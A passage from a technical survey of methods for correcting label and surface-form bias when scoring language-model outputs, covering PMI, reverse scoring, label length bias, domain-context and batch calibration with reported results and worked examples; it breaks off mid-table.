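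Holtzman and colleagues used this to test their theory by flipping COPA, so that the model rated "the bar closed." after both "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so". Changing 3 AM to 3:30AM now made almost no difference, with a log probability of about −12 either way. On flipped COPA, the raw probability, the per-token average and PMI all scored the same, 83.6% for the largest GPT-3. They conclude that surface form competition is the main reason raw scoring does worse than PMI on the original questions.

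The flipped COPA experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three scores would agree even if synonyms had never caused an error. They have to agree because the string they rate is the same for both options, and so are its length and prior. The informative comparison is between raw scoring before and after the flip. Flipping raised raw scoring's accuracy for four of the eight models, left one unchanged and lowered three. For the largest model, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while PMI on the original questions reached 89.2%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original wording is more natural. That is plausible, but it would mean that the flip changed how natural the wording was as well as removing the competition between synonyms.

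It also shows that the equivalence holds only in theory. Bayes' rule applies to one consistent probability distribution, but when a language model reads the same two sentences in opposite orders, joined by different words, its two estimates may not be consistent with each other.

That leaves open which direction works better in practice. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, compared them on eleven datasets with GPT-2 Large. The name comes from machine translation, where a "channel" model rates the source text given a candidate translation. They scored each label by the probability of the input text after the label, treating all labels as equally common. They compared this with the raw label probability and with the label probability divided by its value for a null input, a formula they attribute to both Holtzman's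 and Zhao's groups. The figures are accuracies averaged over the datasets. Worst case means the worst result over four wordings of the labels and, where the prompt had examples, five random draws of them:

| Score | No examples: average / worst case | 16 examples: average / worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Raw label probability | 43.5% / 34.9% | 38.5% / 29.1% |
| Divided by the null input's value | 50.5% / 43.6% | 48.8% / 36.9% |
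| Reverse score | 52.0% / 47.0% | 58.9% / 50.8% |

Adding examples made both forward scores worse on average and the reverse score better. Min and colleagues didn't balance the labels among the examples, which could have introduced majority-label bias. In reverse scoring, the model never has to write the label. Dividing by the null input's value should also have removed this bias, but it did so less reliably. The divided score's best results were higher than the reverse score's on most datasets, but its bad results were much worse. On DBPedia, the 14-topic task, the divided score beat the reverse score by 71.1% to 58.5%.

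Reverse scoring requires the model to process the text once for each label, which means fourteen times on DBPedia. It also doesn't remove bias tied to particular inputs. If the name "Spielberg" is more likely to appear after "positive" than after "negative", it raises the score for Positive in any review that contains it.

*GEN-Z* (Kumar, Park and Tsvetkov, 2023) extended the reverse score with fuller label descriptions. The model reads a sentence such as "This Reddit post contains hate speech about race", which gives the source and subject of the text as well as the label. For each label, the method adds up the probabilities of the text given up to ten paraphrases of the description. With GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, it had the best result on 14 of 17 tasks among methods that use no examples.

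On SST-2, the better descriptions contributed more to the improvement than the change of direction did. PMI had a macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives every class equal weight, of 74.5, and the plain reverse score had 80.0. Describing the source of the text raised that to 87.1, and the paraphrases raised it to 91.7. The PMI baseline was also weak, because Kumar and colleagues put only the marker that opens a text in the denominator. That is close to the unconditional P(y), which Holtzman and colleagues had found unreliable.

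### Does PMI work because of synonyms?

A little algebra shows what PMI can do about synonyms. The probability of "whirlpool bath" is the probability of the whole concept, in any wording, times the share that this wording gets. Here are some invented numbers:

| | Concept after the question | Concept after the domain string | Share of the listed wording | PMI ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whirlpool bath | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1% | 500 |
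| puddle | 0.02 | 0.0005 | 50% | 40 |

The raw probabilities are 0.005 for "whirlpool bath" and 0.01 for "puddle", so raw scoring picks "puddle". In the PMI ratio, the wording's 1% share is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels if it is the same after the question as after the domain string. The ratio then equals the concept's probability divided by its prior.

PMI does more than correct for synonyms. A correction for synonyms alone would pick the concept with the highest probability after the question. Suppose the right answer is "water", and the question raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.6 while raising that of "brine" from 0.0001 to 0.01. PMI picks "brine", whose probability rose a hundredfold, although the model gives "water" sixty times the probability of "brine". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson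 and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a new competition, in which questions compete for each answer. An answer that suits many questions gets a lower score on all of them.

They also found a way to bound the damage that synonyms can do. Add up the probabilities of all the listed options. Whatever is left over is the most that synonyms could have taken, so synonyms can't have changed the model's choice if

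1 − (total probability of the options) < P(best option) − P(second-best option)

If "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", adding it would raise "puddle" to only 0.45, still less than "whirlpool bath".

Wiegreffe and colleagues applied this to six models on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU. Listing the options in the prompt moved most of the probability onto them. When the prompt also included two examples, synonyms could have affected at most 5% of instruction-tuned models' answers.

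If synonyms were the main cause of errors, accuracy should have risen as the options' total probability rose. It did for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, two of the strongest models then available. But OPT 30B and the GPT-3 model curie, which were trained only to predict text, did best with the prompt that put the least probability on the options. Listing the options may raise accuracy for a model that has learned to use such lists and lower it for one that hasn't, regardless of any effect on synonyms.

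PMI improved accuracy whenever the prompt didn't list the options. For FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 it generally lowered accuracy, often by a lot. This pattern fits the synonym theory, since synonyms can take the most probability from an answer when the model hasn't seen the options. It fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that PMI corrects for rare phrases whether or not they have synonyms. The name of an obscure town has no common synonym, but it also gets a low raw probability and gains from the division. The experiments don't show which explanation is right, but the practical advice from Wiegreffe and colleagues doesn't depend on it. For models trained only to predict text, they recommend leaving the options out of the prompt and applying a correction such as PMI. For instruction-tuned models, they recommend listing the options with letters and using no correction.

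### PMI in current evaluations

Evaluators have largely followed that advice, and now usually give strong models lettered options and ask for a letter. According to *OLMES*, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% on ARC Challenge this way, compared with 69.0% when the evaluators scored the text of each answer. PMI remains useful mainly for small models and models early in training, which often can't handle the lettered format.

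For scoring answer texts, OLMES prescribes PMI on ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, where right answers tend to contain unusual phrases. PMI gave the best accuracy for all 15 models tested on OpenBookQA, but for only 10 and 8 of them on the other two datasets. On HellaSwag, dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of characters was best for all 15. OLMES uses no correction for BoolQ, on the grounds that a model should be able to produce "yes" and "no" without one. On MMLU, PMI was best for slightly more than half the models, but OLMES divides by the number of characters because PMI requires an extra calculation for each option.

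*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies PMI to the same three datasets, with "Answer:" as the domain string. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026) mixes the PMI score with the plain one and tunes the mixture for each language and task on validation questions. This tuning requires labelled data, which PMI was meant to avoid.

PMI still performs poorly on ARC Easy. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that an English model of about one billion parameters scored 71.6% with raw probabilities, 66.6% with per-character scores, 65.7% with per-token scores and 61.2% with PMI. Five years earlier, GPT-3 had also scored highest with raw probabilities, followed by the per-token average and then PMI. OLMES found that the per-character score was best for most of its models and that PMI was best for none.

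Besides accuracy, a developer comparing training datasets needs a score that rises steadily as a model improves. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared raw, per-character and PMI scoring on 26 models with two billion parameters each, at 11 points during training. It counted how often each kind of scoring beat an alternative when the rest of the set-up stayed the same. PMI won 66% of these comparisons when judged by how clearly the best model stood out from chance, but only 18% when judged by how steadily scores rose during training.

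With three larger models (seven to nine billion parameters), PMI's 66% fell to 17%. Qian and colleagues call the differences between model sizes only suggestive because they tested just three large models. They recommend dividing by the number of characters, though that method's overall win rate among the small models was just 55%.

### Labels of different lengths

Classification labels can also be several tokens long. Early calibration studies avoided scoring multiple tokens by using one-word labels or by scoring only the first token, which makes "very positive" and "very negative" indistinguishable. Scoring the full label introduces label length bias, a preference for labels based on their length rather than their meaning. On Yahoo questions sorted into ten topics, Llama 3.1 8B chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

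Averaging per token doesn't fully solve this. After "Business &", the word "Finance" is nearly certain, so it raises the average for "Business & Finance" whatever the text is about. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, from November 2025, shows that the same model then gives this label too often.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the average works as well as it does because dividing by length is a rough substitute for PMI. The usual way of splitting text into tokens produces tokens of roughly similar frequency, so the number of tokens in a phrase is a crude estimate of how improbable the phrase is in general. But the count doesn't account for predictable sequences like "Business & Finance", and for those a model's own prior is a better guide.

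Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense combine the two corrections in normalised contextual calibration. For a label y with n tokens, they take the nth root of its probability, which is the geometric mean per token. They do the same with content-free inputs, average over five of them, and divide:

score(y) = P(y | x)^(1/n) / average of P(y | content-free input)^(1/n)

With a single content-free input, the log of this score is

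[ log P(y | x) − log P(y | content-free input) ] / n

This is the log ratio of PMI or contextual calibration, divided by the number of tokens. The log ratio is a sum over tokens, so without the division, errors in the prior can add up. If the dummy input understates each token's log probability by 0.5, a one-token label gains 0.5 and an eight-token label gains 4, which multiplies the longer label's score by about 55.

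In a deliberately extreme test, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense added the long opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* as a sixth sentiment label and gave Llama 3.1 8B an enthusiastic product review. The correct label was "very positive", but "positive" had the highest raw probability. The Dickens passage scored highest under the per-token average and also under contextual calibration applied to the full label, which gave it a probability of 0.99. The combined method gave "very positive" a probability of 0.81.

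On eight classification datasets, with five examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B had these macro-F1 scores:

| Method | AG News (4 labels) | SST-5 (5) | 20 Newsgroups (20) | Banking77 (77) | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 83.8 | 42.3 | 41.0 | 37.8 | 54.2 |
| Per-token average | 85.3 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 36.3 | 54.7 |
| Contextual calibration, full label | 84.0 | 23.9 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 15.4 |
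| Normalised contextual calibration | 78.0 | 38.2 | 67.7 | 59.5 | 63.5 |

Across five models, the combined method beat the next-best alternative by 6.9 to 8.8 points on average. The gain was no smaller for weaker prompts. With no examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.6 using raw probabilities and 46.7 using the combined method. Gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions, where the method raised scores from 24.8 to 37.9 on OpenBookQA but only from 55.7 to 58.4 on CommonsenseQA.

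The near-zero results for full-label contextual calibration need careful interpretation, because Holtzman's ratio also has no length correction, yet it works well on long answers. On CommonsenseQA, PMI raised the largest GPT-3 from 61.0% to 66.7%, while full-label contextual calibration lowered Llama 3.1 8B from 55.7% to 34.7%. These results come from different models and prompts, but the methods also use different denominators. A short string such as "the answer is:" may give a better estimate of a phrase's prior than a prompt whose question is "N/A" or blank.

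The losses on AG News and SST-5 also suggest that the dummy inputs gave a poor estimate of the prior. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that five examples already show the model nearly all the labels in these small label sets, so a correction is unnecessary and does harm. But when they kept the length correction and estimated the prior from real unlabelled texts, the score on SST-5 rose to 49.5, compared with 42.3 for raw probabilities, so a correction could still help on that dataset.

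## Domain-context calibration on hate speech and similar tasks

Domain-context calibration measures the prior with random words taken from the task's texts, because a prior measured with "N/A" misses any bias that comes from those texts' vocabulary. Fei and colleagues introduced the method in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) after finding that contextual calibration often failed on tasks such as detecting hate speech.

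### A prior of 0.95 for "hate"

TweetEval-hate is a dataset for detecting tweets that are hateful towards immigrants or women. Fei and colleagues tested GPT-J on it with the label words "neutral" and "hate". GPT-J favoured neither label when they replaced the tweet with random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when they used random words from the dataset's tweets.

Neither kind of string is hate speech, because random words don't form a statement about anyone. The two kinds differ only in vocabulary. Fei and colleagues attribute the effect to associations a model learns in training, and give the example of a model that classifies patients as sick or healthy from medical descriptions. Most medical writing is about sick people, so common medical words would push the model towards "sick" even when the patient is well.

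"N/A" can't reveal such a bias because it contains none of the words that cause it. With eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J labeled most of the tweets hateful, and it still did after contextual calibration, which raised its macro-F1 from 32.8 to 36.4. A classifier that gives every text the same label scores about 33 when there are two classes of equal size. Domain-context calibration raised GPT-J's score to 61.2.

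### Three sources of label bias

Fei and colleagues sort label biases by where they come from:

- Vanilla-label bias is a preference for a label word itself, whatever the prompt or the text. GPT-3's preference for "book" over "artist" may be an example.
- Context-label bias comes from the prompt, including the choice and order of the in-context examples.
- Domain-label bias comes from the vocabulary of the texts to classify.

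Contextual calibration can already pick up vanilla-label and context-label bias. To measure domain-label bias, Fei and colleagues compare the model's label probabilities on two kinds of random text, both as long as the average text in the dataset:

domain-label bias = ½ × Σ | P(label | random English words) − P(label | random words from the dataset) |

The sum runs over the labels, and the result lies between 0 and 1. If GPT-J splits evenly between the two labels on random English words, its bias on TweetEval-hate is ½ × (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45. Both measurements use the same prompt and label words, so the difference should mostly come from the vocabulary.

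Detection tasks (finding hateful, ironic or offensive texts) had the largest bias by this measure, and entailment tasks had the smallest. Among sentiment tasks, the bias was small for film reviews but much larger for financial statements and lines of poetry. The datasets with a large bias were mostly the same for GPT-J and four sizes of GPT-3, as one would expect if the bias comes from associations common in ordinary text.

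### The procedure

1. Pool the words of the unlabelled texts.
2. Draw as many words at random as the average text contains, and put them in the prompt where the text would go. Keep the in-context examples as they are, and record the label probabilities.
3. Do this 20 times and average the results. Call the average p̄.
4. For each real text, divide each label's probability by its p̄ and choose the label with the largest result.

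With a p̄ of 0.95 for "hate" and 0.05 for "neutral", the corrected classifier labels a tweet "hate" only if the model gives that label a probability above 0.95. The correction subtracts ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, from every tweet's log-odds of "hate".

The method needs no labels beyond those in the prompt, and 50 unlabelled texts were enough for a stable estimate. But random text is a neutral input only if it mixes words from all the classes fairly evenly. If nine tenths of the tweets were hateful, most of the random words would come from hateful tweets, and the correction would also remove some of the extra probability that the model rightly gives to the hateful label. Fei and colleagues list only 5 of their 24 datasets as balanced.

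Domain-context calibration differs from contextual calibration in three ways, which were tested one at a time on GPT-J. Replacing "N/A" with a single random English word helped. On three sentiment datasets, correcting with "N/A" left the model biased towards "positive", and a longer string of "N/A"s made this worse. Using more random English words helped further, especially when the random text was about as long as the texts to classify. Taking the words from the dataset instead brought another large improvement.

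The estimate is specific to one dataset. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied their own correction to another dataset with the same question type, model and prompt, the correction kept at least 80% of its benefit in only 200 of 912 attempts.

### Results on GPT-J and GPT-3

The main test covered 24 datasets: ten for sentiment or topic, four for entailment and ten for detection. Fei and colleagues tested GPT-J on all of them and the largest GPT-3 on only twelve, to limit the cost. They used eight random examples and no instructions in each prompt, and averaged the results over five draws of the examples.

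Domain-context calibration reportedly raised average macro-F1 by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3, in relative terms rather than percentage points. GPT-J's average score over the 24 datasets rose from 48.9 to 59.1, while contextual calibration reached only 50.1. For GPT-3, the scores on the individual datasets average 56.7 before the correction and 64.3 after it. That is a gain of about 13%, so the 18% must come from some other way of averaging.

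The averages also depend on the choice of datasets. Fei and colleagues added several detection datasets because these tend to have the most domain-label bias, and domain-context calibration helps most there. On the one-third of datasets with the largest bias, it was the only method that clearly beat random guessing. Where the bias was small, it had less to correct, and GPT-3's score on SST-2, the film-review task, went from 96.0 to 96.3.

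Giving the model more examples did not remove the bias. These are average macro-F1 scores on three tweet tasks (hate, irony and offensive language):

| Model | Examples | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0 | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J | 8 | 50.8 | 48.4 | 64.2 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3 | 0 | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
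| GPT-3 | 8 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-3 | 16 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 63.1 |

With no examples in the prompt, contextual calibration lowered GPT-J's score by 25 points, to 30.9. A classifier that gives nearly every text the same label would score about the same, so the "N/A" correction probably moved the threshold so far that most of the tweets fell on one side of it.

Larger models didn't solve the problem either. On three datasets with a large bias, GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters didn't improve steadily with size, but domain-context calibration helped at every size. Instruction tuning helped more than size did. On the three tweet tasks, with eight examples and no correction, the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002 scored 58.5 and GPT-3 scored 47.4. Adding a written description of the task raised text-davinci-002's score to 64.1. With the description, contextual calibration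 lowered the score to 56.7, while domain-context calibration raised it to 68.1. The model's best score was 71.9, with domain-context calibration and no task description.

Another way to try to avoid the bias is to choose less loaded label words. When Fei and colleagues replaced "neutral" and "hate" with "favor" and "against", or with the meaningless "X" and "Y", the domain-label bias on TweetEval-hate almost disappeared and GPT-J's uncorrected score improved. But once the bias was corrected, "neutral" and "hate" gave the best score. The word "hate" has unwanted associations, but its meaning also helps the model recognize what it is supposed to detect.

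### Tests on newer models

Results on later models are much less favourable. *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested domain-context calibration on instruction-tuned, seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2, Llama-2 and Mistral. With eight examples, the method raised Qwen2's average macro-F1 over nine datasets from 47.0 to 50.3, but lowered Llama-2's from 60.8 to 53.8 and Mistral's from 61.9 to 54.5.

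On TweetEval-hate, one of the nine, the three models scored 38.0, 39.9 and 59.6 without the correction, and all three scored exactly 27.9 with it, for every draw of examples. The only plausible explanation is that every tweet got the same label. The accuracy was 38.7%, so it must have been the less common label. Uncorrected Qwen2 had an accuracy of 61.3%, which is what a classifier gets by always giving the more common label, so the correction seems to have switched Qwen2 from always giving that label to always giving the other.

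The label words may have contributed. Gundem and colleagues used "non-hate" and "hate", and "non-hate" probably splits into several tokens. Domain-context calibration relies on single-token labels, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*. But Llama-2 and Mistral also gave every text the same label on a task with the labels "objective" and "subjective", so split labels can't easily explain everything. A better estimate of the shift could still help on the tweets, since using an average over real tweets as the prior raised Mistral's score from 59.6 to 63.3.

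Guo and Yuan also found that domain-context calibration had no advantage over contextual calibration. Of their 45 combinations of model and label words with lopsided answers, each method repaired 16, and 15 of those were the same. More than half of their label pairs used film reviews, where Fei and colleagues had found little domain-label bias, so using random words may have added little.

Models also don't always lean towards "hate". In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), several language models labelled 500 Bengali social media posts, and on average they called a fifth as many posts hateful as human annotators did. Either a bias towards the other label or a failure to understand the posts would produce this result, and comparing label counts can't distinguish between them.

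### One average for every text

Each loaded word in a tweet can act as a cue, as the name "Spielberg" did in the film reviews. GPT-J favoured neither label on random English words, so the label offset was about zero, and its bias towards "hate" came from the words in the tweets. Domain-label bias is then roughly the average of many biases tied to particular inputs. Domain-context calibration subtracts this average from every text's score, even when the text has far more or far fewer loaded words than usual.

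Suppose the words of an average tweet add 2.94 to the log-odds of "hate", and consider two invented tweets:

| Tweet | True label | From loaded words | From the meaning | Total | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Strangers keep telling immigrant women like me to shut up and go home. I'm staying." | neutral | +4.5 | −1.0 | +3.5 | +0.56 (hate) |
| "Put every one of them back on the boat." | hate | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 | −0.94 (neutral) |

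Without a correction, the model calls both tweets hateful and is right only about the one about the boat. After the correction, it is wrong about both. Subtracting the average doesn't offset all the loaded words in the harmless tweet about the strangers, and it removes real evidence from the tweet about the boat, which has few loaded words. No other constant would get both right, because the harmless tweet has the higher score.

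Such tweets may be common in test sets. Fei and colleagues point out that people who build hate-speech tests often make them harder by including harmless texts that look hateful, and suggest that this is one source of the large domain-label bias. The correction can still raise the overall score, as it did for GPT-J, because many tweets contain closer to the average number of loaded words.

Recent evidence also suggests that a single word can decide the answer. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) used sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech detectors, and changed only the group each sentence was about, which left the true label the same. The change altered the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax. Subtracting the same amount from every score does not change the gap between the scores of two versions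 of a sentence. It could stop some verdicts from changing by moving the threshold out of that gap, but the threshold might then fall between the scores of other pairs.

### Measuring the bias directly

Fei and colleagues judged their correction mainly by macro-F1. But a correction can raise that score while leaving much of the bias in place, or remove bias without changing the score much. Reif and Schwartz therefore measured label bias separately in their 279-task study of Llama-2, Mistral and Falcon models. They couldn't reuse the distance between a model's outputs on the two kinds of random text, because domain-context calibration is fitted to outputs on random words, and a correction will look good on the inputs used to fit it.

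Their BiasScore uses real texts with known labels, 32 per task, which they kept out of the test set. They average the model's label probabilities over the texts of each true class, then average the results over the classes, so that a common class doesn't dominate. The score is the distance between this final average p̂ and an even split over n labels:

BiasScore = ½ × Σ | p̂(label) − 1/n |

Their other measure, the relative standard deviation or RSD, uses the model's answers instead of its probabilities. It is the standard deviation of the accuracies on the separate classes, divided by the overall accuracy:

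RSD = √( (1/n) × Σ (accuracy on class − overall accuracy)² ) / overall accuracy

If a model is right on 90% of the "yes" texts and 30% of an equal number of "no" texts, the standard deviation of the two accuracies is 0.3, the overall accuracy is 0.6, and the RSD is 0.5.

The two measures can disagree completely. Here are two invented models on a task with equal numbers of both answers:

| | Probability of "yes" when "yes" is right | Probability of "yes" when "no" is right | BiasScore | RSD |
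|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0 |

Model A always answers "yes", but by such a small margin that its BiasScore is low. Model B gets every answer right, although its probabilities lean towards "yes". Reif and Schwartz therefore recommend reporting both BiasScore and a measure of bias in the model's answers.

With two examples or none, the Llama-2 models had an RSD of at least 0.6, and those without instruction tuning had an RSD of about 0.9. On a two-class task, a model that always gives the same answer has an RSD of 1.0. Eight examples lowered the RSD to about 0.4, and sixteen brought little further improvement. Larger and instruction-tuned models had a lower RSD but often a higher BiasScore, so they were more like Model B, with more accurate answers and more lopsided probabilities. Bhatt and Ivanova, who count answers instead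 of averaging probabilities, likewise found that larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly.

Neither measure isolates label bias perfectly. A high RSD can also mean that one class is harder to recognise. Both measures can miss biases that cancel out. For example, if one cue makes a model call harmless tweets hateful and another makes it call hateful tweets harmless equally often, the two classes can have the same accuracy.

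Reif and Schwartz then measured how much bias remained after each correction. Unlike contextual calibration, domain-context calibration reduced the bias and improved performance in many cases, especially with few or no examples in the prompt. It mostly did neither for instruction-tuned models with eight or more examples.

They also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small set of added weights, with 16 labelled examples per task. Fine-tuning improved performance far more than either calibration method and lowered the RSD, but it raised the BiasScore and took much more computation than correcting the model's outputs afterwards.

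Their own remedy, leave-one-out calibration, is the method mentioned earlier that runs the text of each in-context example as the input. The example has to leave the prompt first, or the model could simply copy its label. The formula for the prior is:

p̂(label) = average over classes c of [ average of P(label | text, prompt without that text) over the examples in class c ]

With eight or sixteen examples, this method also beat domain-context calibration by a wide margin on performance and both measures of bias. It performed nearly as well as LoRA and left less bias. With four examples, it was often about as good as the next-best calibration method, although its estimate then rests on only four texts. It needs examples to work, and it still left a considerable RSD on some tasks.

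## Batch calibration from unlabelled inputs

Batch calibration estimates the label prior by averaging the model's label probabilities over a batch of the texts to classify. It needs no dummy input or extra runs of the model, since the classifier has to score those texts anyway. But if nine tenths of the texts are positive, a high average for Positive is not a sign of bias, and dividing by it can make the classifier worse.

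### A dummy pair that looks like a match

*Batch Calibration* starts from the failure of dummy inputs on QNLI, the task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. With one example per class in the prompt, PaLM 2-S, a small version of Google's 2023 language model, got 81.20% of cases right. Contextual calibration lowered its accuracy to 56.86%, not far above chance, and domain-context calibration to 65.62%.

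The dummy prompt for QNLI was "Question: N/A, Sentence: N/A, Answer:". Zhou and colleagues think the matching "N/A" strings push the model towards "entailment", which on QNLI means that the sentence answers the question. They report the same problem on paraphrase tasks, which ask whether two sentences mean the same thing. For random words, they only suspect that chance connections between the random text and the in-context examples distort the measurement.

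Part of this explanation doesn't fit the results. If the dummy pair inflates the measured prior of "entailment", dividing by that prior should push real pairs away from that label. But Zhou and colleagues report that the corrected predictions leaned towards it. The dummy inputs clearly gave a bad estimate on QNLI, though perhaps for another reason.

### Averaging over real texts

For a batch of M texts, the estimated prior of label y is

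p̄(y) = (1/M) × Σ P(y | text, prompt)

The classifier then divides each label's probability by p̄ and picks the label with the largest result. Suppose a model gives four reviews Positive probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.40. Without correction, it classifies three of them as Positive. The average is 0.70, so the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.70 and the third review becomes Negative.

Zhou and colleagues treat this division as equivalent to subtracting each label's average log probability, and they used log probabilities in their experiments. The two differ slightly, because the average of the logs of different probabilities is lower than the log of their average. For the four reviews, the log version puts the threshold at 0.76 instead of 0.70, but the answers are the same.

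A user who can't wait for a full batch can keep a running estimate. After n batches, the next one updates it like this:

new estimate = n/(n+1) × old estimate + 1/(n+1) × average of the new batch

The threshold changes until the estimate stabilises, so the same borderline review may get different answers in the morning and the afternoon. This problem does not affect the published results, because Zhou and colleagues computed the average once, after the model had scored the whole test set. The method does not need that many texts, since about ten unlabelled ones already gave strong results.

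If some labelled data is available, a variant adds one number, the strength γ:

corrected score(y) = log P(y | text) − γ × average log P(y)

A γ of 0 means no correction and a γ of 1 means ordinary batch calibration. Zhou and colleagues tried values between −5 and 5 and kept the one that worked best on 128 labelled texts per class. With two labels, this amounts to tuning the threshold on labelled data. Tuning γ raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy over 13 tasks from 74.3% to 75.3%, but lowered its accuracy on five of them. The largest gain, from 75.0% to 83.9% on the entailment task CB, is five more correct answers on a test set of 56.

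### Prototypical calibration

An earlier method also used real unlabelled texts, but fitted a much more complicated model to them. Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, start from the idea that a model's scores for positive reviews form one cluster and its scores for negative reviews form another, even if both clusters lie on the Positive side of 50%. Their procedure looks for the clusters:

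1. Score a set of unlabelled texts and write each result as a vector with one log probability per label.
2. Fit as many Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters to these vectors as there are labels. The EM algorithm does this by alternating between two steps: estimating how likely each text is to belong to each cluster, and recomputing the clusters' centres and spreads.
3. Match clusters to labels so that the centres give their own labels the highest total log probability.
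4. Repeat from 100 random starting points and keep the fit with the highest total.
5. Give each new text the label of the cluster in which its vector is most probable.

Suppose one cluster centres on a 95% probability of Positive and the other on 70%. The matching step labels the second cluster Negative, although Positive is the more probable label at both centres. A review that scores 72% is then classified as Negative, much as it would be if the threshold for Positive were raised.

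The method raised accuracy by about 13 points on average over no correction and 6 points over contextual calibration, across nine classification datasets and five models ranging from GPT-2 Large to the 176-billion-parameter Bloom. It failed where the scores held no information, as with GPT-2 XL, which stayed near chance on the entailment task RTE.

Zhou and colleagues found it far less reliable on PaLM 2. On BoolQ, it lowered PaLM 2-L's average accuracy from 90.02% to 64.40%, with a standard deviation of 22 points across five sets of in-context examples. On QNLI, the standard deviation for PaLM 2-S was almost 18 points.

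One cause is that EM can reach a different answer from each starting point, which is why Han and colleagues ran it 100 times. Another is that prototypical calibration has many more quantities to estimate than batch calibration. For the 14 topics of DBPedia, it fits 14 clusters, each with 14 coordinates for its centre and 105 numbers for its spread. That makes 1,666 quantities in total, while batch calibration estimates 14 averages. Zhou and colleagues report that prototypical calibration needed more than 500 unlabelled texts before its performance stabilised.

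The clusters that fit the scores best also may not match the classes. Han and colleagues found this when they compared two ways of choosing among the 100 fits. For GPT-J on DBPedia with eight examples, choosing the fit with the highest likelihood gave 83.8% accuracy, and choosing the one that best matched the labels gave 95.1%. The second rule is still limited to the fits that EM found.

### Results on PaLM 2 and a later test

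These are accuracies with one example per class in the prompt, averaged over five sets of examples:

| Method | PaLM 2-S, 13 tasks | PaLM 2-L, 13 tasks | PaLM 2-S, QNLI | PaLM 2-L, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.20% | 75.16% | 81.20% | 82.57% |
| Contextual calibration | 62.39% | 77.83% | 56.86% | 81.17% |
| Domain-context calibration | 64.98% | 76.89% | 65.62% | 78.32% |
| Prototypical calibration | 67.65% | 76.13% | 69.82% | 81.42% |
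| Batch calibration | 74.41% | 81.09% | 82.45% | 79.56% |

Batch calibration has the best average for both models by a clear margin, but the choice of tasks helps it. Twelve of the thirteen tasks have two or more text slots, where dummy inputs do worst. On the thirteenth, SST-2 film reviews, all the corrections scored between 94.3% and 95.8%.

Batch calibration hurt performance on some tasks, including QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. It also lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy on the paraphrase task MRPC from 73.19% to 70.39%. With no examples in the prompt, it raised PaLM 2-S's average only from 63.03% to 64.09%, and lowered accuracy on CB from 85.71% to 67.86%. Those figures come from a single run.

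Batch calibration helped compensate for poorly chosen label words. Zhou and colleagues tried ten pairs of label words on RTE, including some emoji, and uncorrected accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 81.2%. The correction improved accuracy for all ten pairs, and eight reached at least 80%. It also raised the average accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, from 36.7% to 41.5% over six image datasets, so label bias isn't limited to text classification.

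A recent test on computer logs is much less encouraging. *TriCalRAG* (2026) asked Qwen2.5-14B and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral-Small whether short log excerpts showed an anomaly. Exactly half of the excerpts did, which should suit batch calibration. Each combination of model, dataset and prompt style counted as degenerate if the model labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the excerpts anomalous. Of the 24 combinations, 11 were degenerate without a correction, 10 with contextual calibration and 12 with batch calibration.

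This is surprising, because subtracting an average usually leaves a fairly even split, as it did in all 45 of Guo and Yuan's lopsided cases. Very skewed scores could explain it. If 90 of 100 excerpts score 0.99 and the other ten score 0.10, the average is 0.90, and subtracting it still leaves 90% of the excerpts classified as anomalous. Subtracting the median would split the excerpts evenly, but that helps only if the scores rank them well. Adding the three most similar labelled incidents to the prompt worked better than either correction, and left none of the eight combinations degenerate.

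### When the classes are unbalanced

Dividing by the batch average makes sense if an unbiased model would give every label the same average probability. That is true only if the classes are about equally common in the batch. Zhou and colleagues list the need for a batch as a limitation, but not the need for that batch to be balanced.

Consider 1,000 invented reviews, 900 of them positive, and a model that is calibrated in the statistician's sense.

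| Probability of Positive | Reviews | Truly positive | Truly negative | Answer without correction | Answer after batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
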